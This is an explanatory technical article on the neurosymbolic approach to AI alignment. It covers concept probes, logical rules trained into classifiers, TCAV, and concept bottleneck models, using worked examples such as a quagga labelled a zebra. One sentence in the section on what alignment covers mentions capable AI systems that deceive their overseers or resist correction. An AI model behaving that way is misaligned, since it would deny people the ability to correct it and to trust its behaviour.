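# The neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment: concept-based explanations and learning from human revision

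## What the method is and the ideas it needs

The neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment is a method for inspecting and correcting neural networks with formal logic. A person locates human concepts inside a network, asks logical questions about how the network uses them, and writes any correction as a logical rule, which further training adds to the network. Wagner and Garcez (2024), two computer scientists at City, University of London, named the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* and illustrated it with an image classifier and with models that predict income, credit risk and repeat offending.

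Their main example is a photograph of a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, which the image classifier labels a zebra. To find out why, a person can ask whether the network finds stripes in the picture, whether it finds a horse-like animal there, and whether it treats striped horse-like animals in general as zebras. The answer to each question is close to yes. If the person disagrees with the label, they can write a rule that a striped horse-like animal which is not black and white is not a zebra. After a few rounds of further training, the network no longer classifies the quagga as a zebra. Zoologists do count the quagga as a kind of zebra, so the original label was defensible. The method lets people impose the behaviour they want, but it does not establish whether they are right to want it.

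### What "alignment" covers

Alignment here means that a model's behaviour matches what people intend and value. Wagner and Garcez work with classifiers, which take in a photograph or a loan file and return a label. In their examples, misalignment means that the user rejects a label, or that a credit model treats men and women of the same risk class differently. This is far narrower than the sense used in much alignment research, which aims to prevent harm from highly capable systems that might pursue their own goals, deceive their overseers or resist correction. A classifier makes no plans, and the method does not account for a model that hides things from the person inspecting it.

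The two demonstrations cover only part of alignment, even in the narrow sense. One of the journal's reviewers objected that going from fairness and explanation to value alignment was "a big step" and that the manuscript had not argued for it sufficiently. Wagner (2024) reproduces the comment in *NAI Review Revision* and promises a fuller discussion. In the published paper, Wagner and Garcez largely accept the point. They write that fairness and explanation do not guarantee value alignment, and they leave privacy, autonomy and the avoidance of harm to future work.

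The modest definition has one practical advantage in that people can measure this kind of alignment. If a user can state the wanted behaviour as a formula, they can calculate how well the network complies with it as a number. How useful that number is depends on whether the symbols in the formula mean what the user thinks they mean, and a good part of the later difficulty comes from this dependence.

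### Networks, layers and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The calculation runs in layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation.

If a unit receives the inputs 0.8 and 0.3, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the sum is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. Output units often use the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.8 into about 0.69. If the unit stands for the label "zebra", an output of 0.69 weakly favours that label.

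Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the desired one. For a picture of a zebra, a standard loss is the negative logarithm of the output, here −ln 0.69, or 0.37. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight or the bias increased slightly. Here it is −0.25 for the first weight, −0.09 for the second and −0.31 for the bias, so raising any of them slightly would lower the loss. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction. Subtracting half the gradient changes the weights to 2.12 and −0.95 and the bias to −0.34. The output for the same picture rises to 0.74, and the loss falls to 0.30. Training a large network repeats this for millions of weights over many pictures.

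This procedure does not label the units in the middle layers. A network may learn to respond to stripes because they help distinguish zebras from horses, but the response can be spread over hundreds of activations, with no single unit representing stripes. A concept here is a property that a person can name, such as "striped", and that a network may represent internally. The method detects concepts with a concept probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a layer's activations as input and predicts whether the concept is present.

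The loss can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the network's weights, even one that doesn't involve labels, which is why a logical rule can be used to train the network.

### Predicates, connectives and quantifiers

The rules come from first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A predicate is a logical symbol for a concept or an output class; it takes an input and returns a truth value. Thus zebra(x) is true if x is a zebra. Connectives build larger statements out of smaller ones: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Quantifiers fix the scope, with ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "at least one". Put together, they give rules such as

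∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

which reads "everything horse-like and striped is a zebra". An if-then statement fails only where the first part holds and the second does not. A photograph of a dog therefore cannot count against this rule, while a striped donkey under the label "donkey" does.

Textbook logic has two truth values, true and false. Neural networks produce numbers in between, so the method uses a logic in which a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1, measuring how far a formula holds. The Logic Tensor Network (LTN) framework provides this logic and makes the truth values of first-order formulas differentiable, so one can compute a gradient through a formula and back into the network's weights. Grounding links a logical symbol to the numbers in the network that give it its value. For example, the output unit for zebras grounds zebra(x), and a concept probe grounds stripe(x).

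This borrowing changes the meaning of "every". In ordinary logic, "every zebra has stripes" includes zebras that nobody has photographed. In an LTN, the quantifier takes a kind of average over the available pictures, so one exception lowers the truth value but doesn't make the statement completely false. Wagner and Garcez acknowledge this gap. They conjecture, without proof, that only reasoning with the symbols can go beyond what a network generalises to on its own.

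Users question the network in logic, although plain English would be easier for them. The method's proponents prefer logic because English is ambiguous, whereas a formula has a fixed structure and a value that people can compare from one version of the network to the next. They admit that writing good formulas is hard and suggest software that would translate ordinary questions into logic.

### Ways of joining the two halves

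Neurosymbolic AI refers to systems that combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which are programs that manipulate explicit symbols according to defined rules. Researchers define its scope differently. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026, count a system as neurosymbolic only if it has an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations and those operations take a direct part in training or inference. This excludes a language model that only looks things up in a document store. Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, excludes a language model whose only claim to the label is that its inputs and outputs are words.

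One way to join the neural and symbolic halves is to use rules as a training signal. The designer adds the rules to the loss as formulas, and gradient descent pushes the network towards satisfying them. After training, the rules remain only through their effect on the weights. Mättas and colleagues found that this method accounts for the largest share of measured performance gains in the literature they coded.

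Other designers keep the rules in a separate reasoning layer. In some systems, the network turns a picture or a sentence into symbols, and a conventional program reasons over them. In others, the program checks the network's answers and rejects those that break a rule, as when a proof checker checks a language model's proofs. The rules then hold strictly when the system is used, if the network has produced the right symbols.

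Knowledge extraction works in the opposite direction, producing a symbolic description of the trained network, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. Researchers judge the description by its fidelity, which is how closely it agrees with the network.

The alignment method combines knowledge extraction with rules in the loss function. No separate program enforces these rules after training, so a correction holds only as far as the network has learned it. Although the correction looks like a strict rule, there is no logical guarantee that the network will satisfy it.

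### The neurosymbolic cycle

The neurosymbolic cycle is a loop of training a network, extracting symbolic knowledge from it, revising that knowledge and training it back into the network. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), a survey of the field, gives the classical order: translate background knowledge into the network, learn from examples, reason by running the network, and extract what it has learned. The alignment version can start with no background knowledge. Wagner and Garcez described this version most explicitly in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI* (March 2021), where they wrote the loop as an algorithm. The steps below combine their algorithm with the concept probes of the later work.

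1. Train the network on data in the usual way. The knowledge base, which is the set of formulas that the network is to satisfy, may be empty at this point.
2. Ground the symbols. The user chooses concepts, gathers example pictures that show each one and others that do not, and fits a concept probe to each. Output classes such as "zebra" already have a unit of their own.
3. Pose a query: a logical formula whose truth value the user computes on the trained network, either for one picture or over a whole collection.
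4. Compare the answer with what the network ought to be doing.
5. If the two differ, write a revision. The user puts the wanted behaviour into a formula and adds it to the knowledge base, where it becomes a constraint on further training.
6. Retrain from the saved weights, without starting afresh, so that the combined truth value of the knowledge base rises.
7. Query again, and go round until the answers are acceptable.

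The fairness algorithm automates part of the fourth step. The user sets a minimum truth value, and the algorithm adds any query scoring below that value to the knowledge base. This makes sense when the query states what should be true, for instance that men and women in the same risk class receive the same prediction. It would not help in the quagga example, where the user wants to lower the score of a high-scoring formula, the one that makes every striped horse-like animal a zebra. Because the score doesn't show whether a formula describes what the network does or states what it should do, a person has to decide that for each formula.

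The method also needs a way to decide when to stop. The fairness work uses a fairness metric. In the 2024 version, the loop runs "until values are deemed to have been aligned", and the user makes that judgment. The procedure has no step for cases where two experts want incompatible rules.

Garcez has since summarized the cycle as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat", and now describes extraction as the main bottleneck in applying it at scale. The essay cites the 2024 paper as its worked example of using the cycle for alignment.

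### Where the proposal came from

Logic has been part of neural network research from the start. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that simple threshold units can compute "and", "or" and "not". Bader and Hitzler's 2005 survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, starts its history of the field with this result. The survey already includes a diagram of the cycle, in which a symbolic system feeds expert knowledge into a network and receives learned knowledge back. By then Garcez had worked on both directions for some years, first on CILP, a system that turned logic programs into trainable networks, and then on extracting rules from the networks.

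In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) gave an algorithm that extracts rules from a network and proved it sound, meaning that every rule it extracts holds for the network. For a restricted class that they call regular networks, the algorithm is also complete, meaning that it finds every such rule. For other networks, it extracts rules from regular subnetworks and combines them, and it remains sound.

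Deep networks became too complex for this kind of extraction. In *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, a doctoral thesis that Garcez supervised, Wagner (2022) tested a more recent substitute, in which a readable decision tree learns to imitate the network. On handwritten digits, a tree four layers deep reached 91 per cent accuracy, against 99 for the network it copied. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, the figures were 78 and 93. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the best tree reached about 35 per cent, and the patterns it had learned made no sense to a reader. Wagner concluded that an explanation should work with the network's own internal representations, at the level of concepts, because a simple stand-in cannot match the network's performance. Wagner also objected that explanation methods in general give experts information about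 the model but no way to put their own knowledge back into it.

The remedy had already appeared in two papers from 2021. The March paper on fairness used Logic Tensor Network (LTN) constraints to reduce unequal treatment in three data sets. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (Wagner and Garcez, 2021), presented at a workshop in December, added concepts, with the zebra and the quagga as examples. The 2024 journal article combined the two approaches and presented them as a way to align AI, as an alternative to training on human preferences.

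The 2001 algorithm generated the rules itself. In the 2021 procedure, a person proposes a formula and the network is used to compute its truth value. This is feasible for a large image classifier, but it tests only the formulas that someone thinks to propose, and Wagner and Garcez have no counterpart to the earlier soundness proof.

The 2024 journal article reports no new experiments. Its quagga figures match those in the 2021 workshop paper to the second decimal and come from GoogLeNet, an image classifier published in 2015. Its fairness results date from March 2021. Mostly, the framing changed. The workshop paper had defined explainable AI as the alignment of a model's behaviour with human values, but the thesis, a month later, replaced "human values" with "human comprehension". The two are easy to confuse, but people can understand a model that conflicts with human values. For example,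 a bank may understand perfectly well how its credit model treats one group worse than another.

### The two promises

According to the 2024 paper, AI systems will be able to learn from human revision, and people will be better able to evaluate what those systems can do.

A higher truth value after retraining is necessary but far from sufficient to show that revision works as promised. The network must also apply the correction to new pictures, attach it to the concept the user had in mind rather than one that happens to appear with it, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. The natural test of the promise about evaluation is to give people the explanations and see whether their judgements of the model improve. Wagner and Garcez base their case on truth values, accuracy and fairness scores, and include no experiment with users.

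## Finding human concepts in a trained network

The truth value of a formula such as "every striped, horse-like animal is a zebra" is useful only if stripe(x) measures stripes. The network already has an output unit for zebras, but the user has to build the probe for stripes, and any error in that probe affects every later query and correction.

### Fitting a concept probe

The user picks a layer l of the trained network and gathers two sets of pictures: positives P, which show the concept, and negatives N, which do not. Each picture goes through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and the user records the activations at the chosen layer, written f_l(x). The probe has one weight for each activation, collected in a vector v, and a bias b. It computes

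p(x) = σ(v · f_l(x) + b)

where the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up", and σ is the sigmoid function. Gradient descent adjusts v and b to reduce the loss

L = −(average of ln p(x) over P) − (average of ln(1 − p(x)) over N)

which is small when p(x) is near 1 for the positives and near 0 for the negatives.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the fitted stripe probe has v = (3, −1) and b = −1. A picture with activations (1.2, 0.4) gets a score of 3 × 1.2 − 0.4 − 1 = 2.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.90. A second picture, with activations (0.2, 0.9), gets −1.3, which becomes 0.21. The probe therefore classifies the first picture as striped and the second as not striped.

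Real layers have thousands of activations, far more than the user has pictures, so a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 concepts with 50 positives and 50 negatives each, and every probe classified its own training pictures perfectly. Only accuracy on held-out pictures is informative. Wagner drops any concept whose probe has an accuracy below 0.85, reasoning that the network has not formed a distinct representation of it. With 100 held-out pictures, a measured accuracy of 0.85 has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, so a borderline concept can pass or fail by chance.

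### From concept vectors to logical predicates

The probe comes from an earlier method. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, which is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. It points from the activations of pictures without the concept towards those of pictures with it. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how a class score responds to a small push in that direction. If h(z) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from the activations z, before any conversion to a probability, the sensitivity for a picture x is

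S(x) = ∇h(f_l(x)) · v

that is, the gradient of the score multiplied by the concept vector. In the two-unit example, the vector scaled to length 1 is (0.95, −0.32). If the zebra score is 2z₁ + z₂, its gradient is (2, 1) and the sensitivity is 2 × 0.95 − 0.32 = 1.58. A push of 0.1 towards "striped" therefore raises the zebra score by about 0.16.

In a real network the gradient differs from picture to picture. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. If the push raises the zebra score for 27 of 30 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9, while 0.5 would mean no consistent effect. A negligible rise counts as much as a large one. Since even a random collection of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues refit the concept's vector against fresh batches of random negatives, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly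 from 0.5.

Wagner and Garcez keep the probe but don't use the derivative. They take the probe's output p(x) as the truth value of stripe(x). This gives the user a value for each individual picture, which can be used in formulas and in later training.

Wagner compared the resulting truth values with TCAV scores for three concepts at nine layers of GoogLeNet, using 30 pictures of zebras. For the same concept, the TCAV scores varied considerably between layers while the truth values stayed stable, which Wagner counts in favour of the truth values. This is weak evidence, because the two measure different things. A probe can detect visible stripes at every layer, but a TCAV score depends on how the remaining layers respond when the activations are pushed towards the concept, and that changes with depth.

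A predicate also depends on the size of the weights, which a concept activation vector discards. When a probe separates its training pictures perfectly, larger weights always reduce the loss further, so the weights have no finite best value unless large ones are penalised, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out. Multiplying v and b by ten leaves every yes-or-no classification unchanged but turns a truth value of 0.62 into 0.99. A user who wants to treat 0.62 as a moderate degree of belief should check that roughly 62 per cent of held-out pictures with this value show the concept.

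### Choosing the layer and the examples

Wagner and Garcez allow any layer to be searched for concepts, but in a convolutional network, the common design for image classifiers, they generally use the one just before the final classifier. Early layers respond mostly to lines, textures and colours, and late layers to whole objects. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a late layer to look for things like crosswalks and skyscrapers. By the same reasoning, a late layer suits "horse-like", while "striped" may be clearer in an earlier one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also bases the choice of layer on the concept and the architecture.

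Picking the layer with the most accurate probe is unreliable. Concepts tend to become more linearly separable towards the output, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers of ResNet50, another image classifier, where a push in the "dog" direction did not clearly favour the dog breeds.

A probe's negative examples matter as much as its positive ones. Wagner and Garcez used 150 pictures of each concept and as many negatives. Where concepts could occur together, they drew the negatives from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, avoiding both the class and the concepts under study. Random photographs are easy to get, but a stripe probe can tell stripes from them by responding to any bold texture. Contrasting negatives, such as dotted and meshed patterns, make the probe rely on what distinguishes stripes from similar patterns. Kim and colleagues used contrasting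 negatives in many of their experiments, and *ConEx* (2026), a method for mapping where concepts appear in a picture, takes all its negatives from other concepts. However, a probe fitted only on patterns has had no examples like a plain brown horse, so its value for one means little. For queries that range over thousands of ordinary photographs, a mixture of random and contrasting negatives is safer.

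Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derived the mean and covariance of the vector from the distributions of the examples, and concluded that it can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the number of these negatives also matters, because the bias falls without limit as random negatives are added to a fixed set of positives. This does not harm TCAV, which ignores the bias. For a predicate, however, having ten times as many negatives as positives would lower the bias by roughly ln 10, or 2.3, which would reduce a truth value of 0.73 to 0.21. Averaging the loss separately over positives and negatives, as in the formula above, largely removes the shift.

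The user must also decide whether concepts exclude one another. Wagner and Garcez use a softmax for "black and white" and "colourful", so the outputs of the two probes sum to 1. The truth value of "not black and white" then equals that of "colourful", and a rule can use either. Stripes and dots need separate sigmoids, because an animal may have both. If each probe gives such an animal a raw score of 3, the sigmoids output 0.95 for each concept, whereas a softmax would output 0.5 for each.

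### Where the concepts come from

Wagner and Garcez took labelled pictures from Broden, a collection that merges several annotated image sets and has labels for a wide range of textures, objects and other visual properties. Their concepts were stripes, dots, zigzags and "equid", the horse family. Many of Broden's pictures come with outlines of the objects in them, which later let the user check whether a probe responds to the object or to its surroundings. When a ready-made collection lacks a concept an expert cares about, the expert has to gather examples, but need not gather many. Kim and colleagues describe experiments with 30 pictures from a search engine.

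Describing concepts in text avoids the need to gather examples. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to place each image close to its caption in a shared vector space. The user writes "a striped animal" and some alternatives. The program measures the cosine similarity between the picture and each description, divides it by a constant called the temperature, and applies a softmax. If the similarity is 0.28 for "striped" and 0.24 for "plain", and the temperature is 0.01, "striped" gets a truth value of 0.98. If the user adds "zigzag" and it scores 0.27, the value for "striped" falls to 0.72, even though the picture is the same.

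A more basic limit is that the text route describes only how CLIP represents the picture. CLIP was the model under inspection in Wagner's experiments, but someone who wants to inspect GoogLeNet must still fit the probe to GoogLeNet's activations, even if they use CLIP to sort pictures into positives and negatives.

With either source, the user has to think of the concept first. Automatic labelling starts from the network and searches for a name. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, survey the main techniques. In the best known, Network Dissection, researchers compare the region of a picture where a unit is active with the region that annotators have marked as, say, "head", and give the unit that label if the overlap is large enough. (Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for large language models, find directions in a layer before anyone names them.)

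Dalal and colleagues searched a far larger vocabulary, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They trained a classifier to recognise ten kinds of scene and examined the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20 per cent. A logic program then used the objects annotators had listed in each picture to find the class that best separated the two groups. To test each label, they downloaded new pictures of it from Google Images and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of them activated the neuron. They ran the same test on labels from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match neurons with 20,000 common English words, and on labels GPT-4 proposed from the lists of objects.

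| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Confirmed labels that passed a significance test on further pictures | Different labels among those confirmed | Mean accuracy of linear probes for the proposed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia hierarchy | 20 | 19 | 19 | 0.915 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0.916 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 | 0.876 |

GPT-4 labelled more neurons, but with broad, repeated names such as "Living Room" and "Street Scene". The hierarchy gave more specific labels, some odd, such as "footboard, chain". In a separate study, human judges found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than the hierarchy's.

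The best example is a neuron labelled "crosswalk", which activated for 43 of the 47 crosswalk pictures that Dalal and colleagues held back for the significance test, and for 29 per cent of the other pictures. The rule for confirming a label takes no account of those other pictures, even though some neurons activate for most of them. The neuron labelled "central reservation" activated for 96 per cent of pictures of central reservations and 85 per cent of all other pictures. Counting only activations above 40 per cent of the neuron's maximum reduced the false responses from 85 to 20 per cent.

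Combining neurons also helps. One skyscraper neuron responded to 99 per cent of skyscraper pictures, but also to 55 per cent of other pictures. Four skyscraper neurons were all active for 81 per cent of skyscraper pictures and only 13 per cent of others. Information about a concept therefore seems to be spread over several units, so a probe on the whole layer is preferable once the user has a name to test. Automatic labels are most useful for suggesting names that the user would not have thought of.

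### Probes that respond to something else

A probe learns whatever separates its positives from its negatives, which may be a feature that merely accompanies the concept. To find out how often this happens, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately built faulty probes. They trained an ordinary probe for "horse", collected horseless pictures that it misclassified as containing horses, and trained a new probe with those pictures as its positives, so that its training examples included no horses. Across all 148 concepts, the faulty probes recognised the actual concept with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, against 81 per cent for ordinary probes. The vectors of the faulty and ordinary probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of only 0.44.

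In another test, the researchers replaced the background of each picture with a random one. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 0.83 to 0.55, where guessing would give 0.50. Some of the loss may be due to the altered pictures looking unnatural, but maps of where the evidence came from also suggest that the probes relied on the background. On average, only 16 per cent of the evidence for a concept lay inside the outline of the object. The map for "building" often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

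Wagner's threshold would have rejected the average probe in these experiments, but it offers little protection against probes that detect the wrong concept. If the horses in a user's pictures all stand in pastures, a probe for pastures can reach 0.95. In the quagga example, the pictures for "equid" included zebras, so the equid probe could partly be responding to stripes. A user can check this with pictures that separate the two concepts, such as plain horses and striped cloth. If the equid probe gives the cloth a high value, the formula equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) counts stripes twice.

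Some changes to how probes are fitted help a little, but none of the designs that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried removed the problem. They trained probes to match the outlines of objects, and summed each type of activation over all positions in the picture so that location no longer mattered. With both changes, accuracy on random backgrounds rose to 0.61, but accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped to 0.73.

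### Unstable and missing concepts

Fitting a probe for the same concept with different random negatives gives different vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on pictures, tables, text and models that combine pictures with text. TCAV scores also vary, so a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and beyond a certain point more examples often do not help. This is because the score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, and sensitivities close to zero can change sign between runs. Averaging the score over many runs reduces the variation.

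To get a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the positives instead of fitting a classifier. This takes about 1/46 of the time and is at least as stable for a given amount of computing. *ConEx* uses the same calculation, also for its robustness. But a stable vector can still be wrong. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, the average includes the pasture at nearly full strength, and the one horse on a beach barely changes it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifier probes kept improving with more training pictures, while vectors from averages did not. Refitting on new random negatives can show that a vector is unstable, but detecting a wrong vector requires pictures in which the concept and its usual surroundings appear separately.

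Low accuracy on held-out pictures is easier to notice than a false success, but harder to interpret. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a fast way to compute concept vectors, follows Kim and colleagues in taking it as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. But the network may encode the concept in a way that no linear probe can accurately detect. For example, a concept might be present exactly when one of two units is active and the other is not. Positive examples then have activations (1, 0) or (0, 1), and negative examples have (0, 0) or (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so the best linear probe classifies only three of the four patterns correctly, even though the activations determine whether the concept is present.

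Fitting a non-linear classifier to the same activations helps to tell the two cases apart. If it succeeds where the linear probe failed, the activations do contain the information. Dalal and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on the 69 concepts from the Wikipedia hierarchy, and both had a mean accuracy of 0.915. Linear probes therefore seem to miss little for ordinary objects in a late layer. If both classifiers fail, the user should try other layers and better examples before concluding that the network lacks the concept.

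### Presence and use

Even a perfect probe shows only that a layer contains information about a concept. The probe is fitted after training, and Lee and colleagues warn that the network does not necessarily rely on the features the probe finds.

In the two-unit example, network A computes its zebra score as 2z₁ + z₂, and network B as z₁ + 3z₂. For the picture with activations (1.2, 0.4), the stripe probe gives 0.90 in both networks, and both classify the picture as a zebra, with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.92. A query that uses only these values cannot tell the networks apart. Moving the activations backwards along the stripe vector until the probe gives 0.10 changes them to (−0.12, 0.84). The probability of "zebra" then falls to 0.65 in network A but stays at 0.92 in network B, because the decrease in z₁ equals the increase in 3z₂.

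The causal test of whether a network uses a concept is to change the activations along the concept vector, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes. The test needs many pictures and a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions. TCAV is a version that uses very small changes. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues applied TCAV to "dog" in ResNet50, a change towards the concept raised the probability of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, and that of most other classes about half the time. Lee and colleagues report larger interventions, including one in which researchers removed the units for "tree" from an image generator and got scenes with fewer trees.

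Wagner and Garcez dropped the derivative, the part of TCAV that addressed whether the network uses a concept to classify. The truth value of zebra(x) → stripe(x) measures how closely the label and the probe's reading go together on the chosen pictures. Since nearly all zebras have visible stripes, the value would be high even for a network that recognised zebras by their manes. Wagner and Garcez nevertheless describe it as an insight into how important stripes are for the classification.

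In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without microscope lenses, so it could not have learned to treat a lens as a sign of cancer. They then inspected it using sets of pictures in which the correlation between lenses and melanomas, a type of skin cancer, rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's importance, as measured by a linear probe, rose to as much as 12 per cent of the total for all concepts and classes, even though the classifier had not changed.

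Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome, and gives shared variation to the strongest contributor. It assigned the lens less than 1 per cent in the last two layers. In simulated pictures, the researchers could establish each concept's true importance by intervening on it. On a scale from 0 (exact agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON's error in the next-to-last layer was 0.22, against 0.39 for the best alternative. ICON is a better screening tool than a set of separate probes, but it relies on correlations, and a concept can account for much of the variation in a layer without affecting the output.

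The causal test also has a weakness, because it relies on the vector found by the probe. If the stripe vector also contains some savannah, a push along it adds savannah, and the zebra score may rise for reasons unrelated to stripes. Editing the picture avoids this problem. The user paints out the stripes, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks the probe's output and the class score. If both fall, the probe has found stripes and the network uses them. If only the probe's output falls, the network represents stripes but this classification does not depend on them. If only the class score falls, the network uses stripes and the probe is measuring something else.

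## Building the concepts into the network instead

A probe tests for a concept in a network that was trained without it, and the rest of the network may never use what the probe finds. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because one part of the network predicts a list of named concepts and a second part computes the answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older idea for deep networks and showed that correcting the predicted concepts can improve the answers.

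### Two functions and three ways to train them

The first function, g, maps an input x to a list of concept values. The second, f, maps those values to the answer, so the whole model computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

For a photograph, g might give values for "striped", "horse-like" and "black and white", which f turns into a probability of "zebra". For a table of loan applications, g might predict "stable income" and "heavily indebted" from the raw entries. Training requires examples with a label y for the answer and a label c for every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

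- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concept labels, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Only when the model is in use does f receive g's predictions.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ). The first term is the loss on the answer, the second adds up the losses on the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" can mean anything.

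They tested the models on about 36,000 knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The x-ray models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Typical error in x-ray grade (root mean square) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
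| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points.

### Correcting one concept

In a test-time intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with the one they believe is right, and f recomputes the answer. Suppose f calculates

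zebra score = 4 × striped + 3 × horse-like + 2 × black-and-white − 6.5

and applies the sigmoid function. For a zebra standing in tall grass, g misses the stripes and outputs 0.20, 0.95 and 0.90. The score is −1.05, which gives "zebra" a probability of 0.26. A person who can see the stripes sets the first value to 1. The score rises to 2.15 and the probability to 0.90. No weight has changed, so the model can make the same mistake on the next zebra in tall grass.

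An intervention of this kind would not help with the quagga. Its correct concept values are 1, 1 and 0, which give a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, so the model classifies it as a zebra even when every concept value is right. The user disagrees with f, which is a short weighted sum that can be edited directly. Raising the weight of "black and white" from 2 to 4 and lowering the constant to −8.5 reduces the quagga's probability to 0.18 and leaves the score of any animal with a black-and-white value of 1 unchanged. The edit serves the same purpose as the logical rule in the quagga example, and it is permanent and needs no retraining. Editing f this way is practical only when f is small enough to read, and the bird model's f has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights.

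### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues simulated the person's corrections by copying the correct values from the data set. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of related concepts. The independent models benefited most because their f had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and all birds of a species share the same concept values. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this optimism for the birds.

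Results with people are more modest. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with a total of 705 participants, some of whom could change the values of six concepts. In a task with two species of sparrow, participants changed 33 per cent of the wrong concept values and 5 per cent of the right ones. They classified 88 per cent of the birds correctly when they made a change and 79 per cent when they did not. With fraudulent emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, changes brought no gain. About a third of the participants who could make changes never did.

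The difference between 88 and 79 per cent is weak evidence that corrections help, because participants chose when to make them. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer. Participants who could change the concepts classified 83 per cent of the sparrows correctly, against 82 per cent for those who could only look at the concepts.

In a standard bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves related concepts unchanged, even though a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, spreads the correction by assuming that each picture fits one of several hidden profiles, each a typical combination of concepts. Suppose a picture is equally likely to fit a dark profile or a light one, and black crowns and black throats each have a probability of 0.9 in the dark profile and 0.1 in the light one. The probability of a black throat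 is then 0.5 at first. When a person confirms a black crown, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the dark profile to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Corrections improved Park's model more than the other models on all four data sets tested. Even without corrections, it classified 72.4 per cent of the birds correctly, against 67.3 per cent for a standard bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts.

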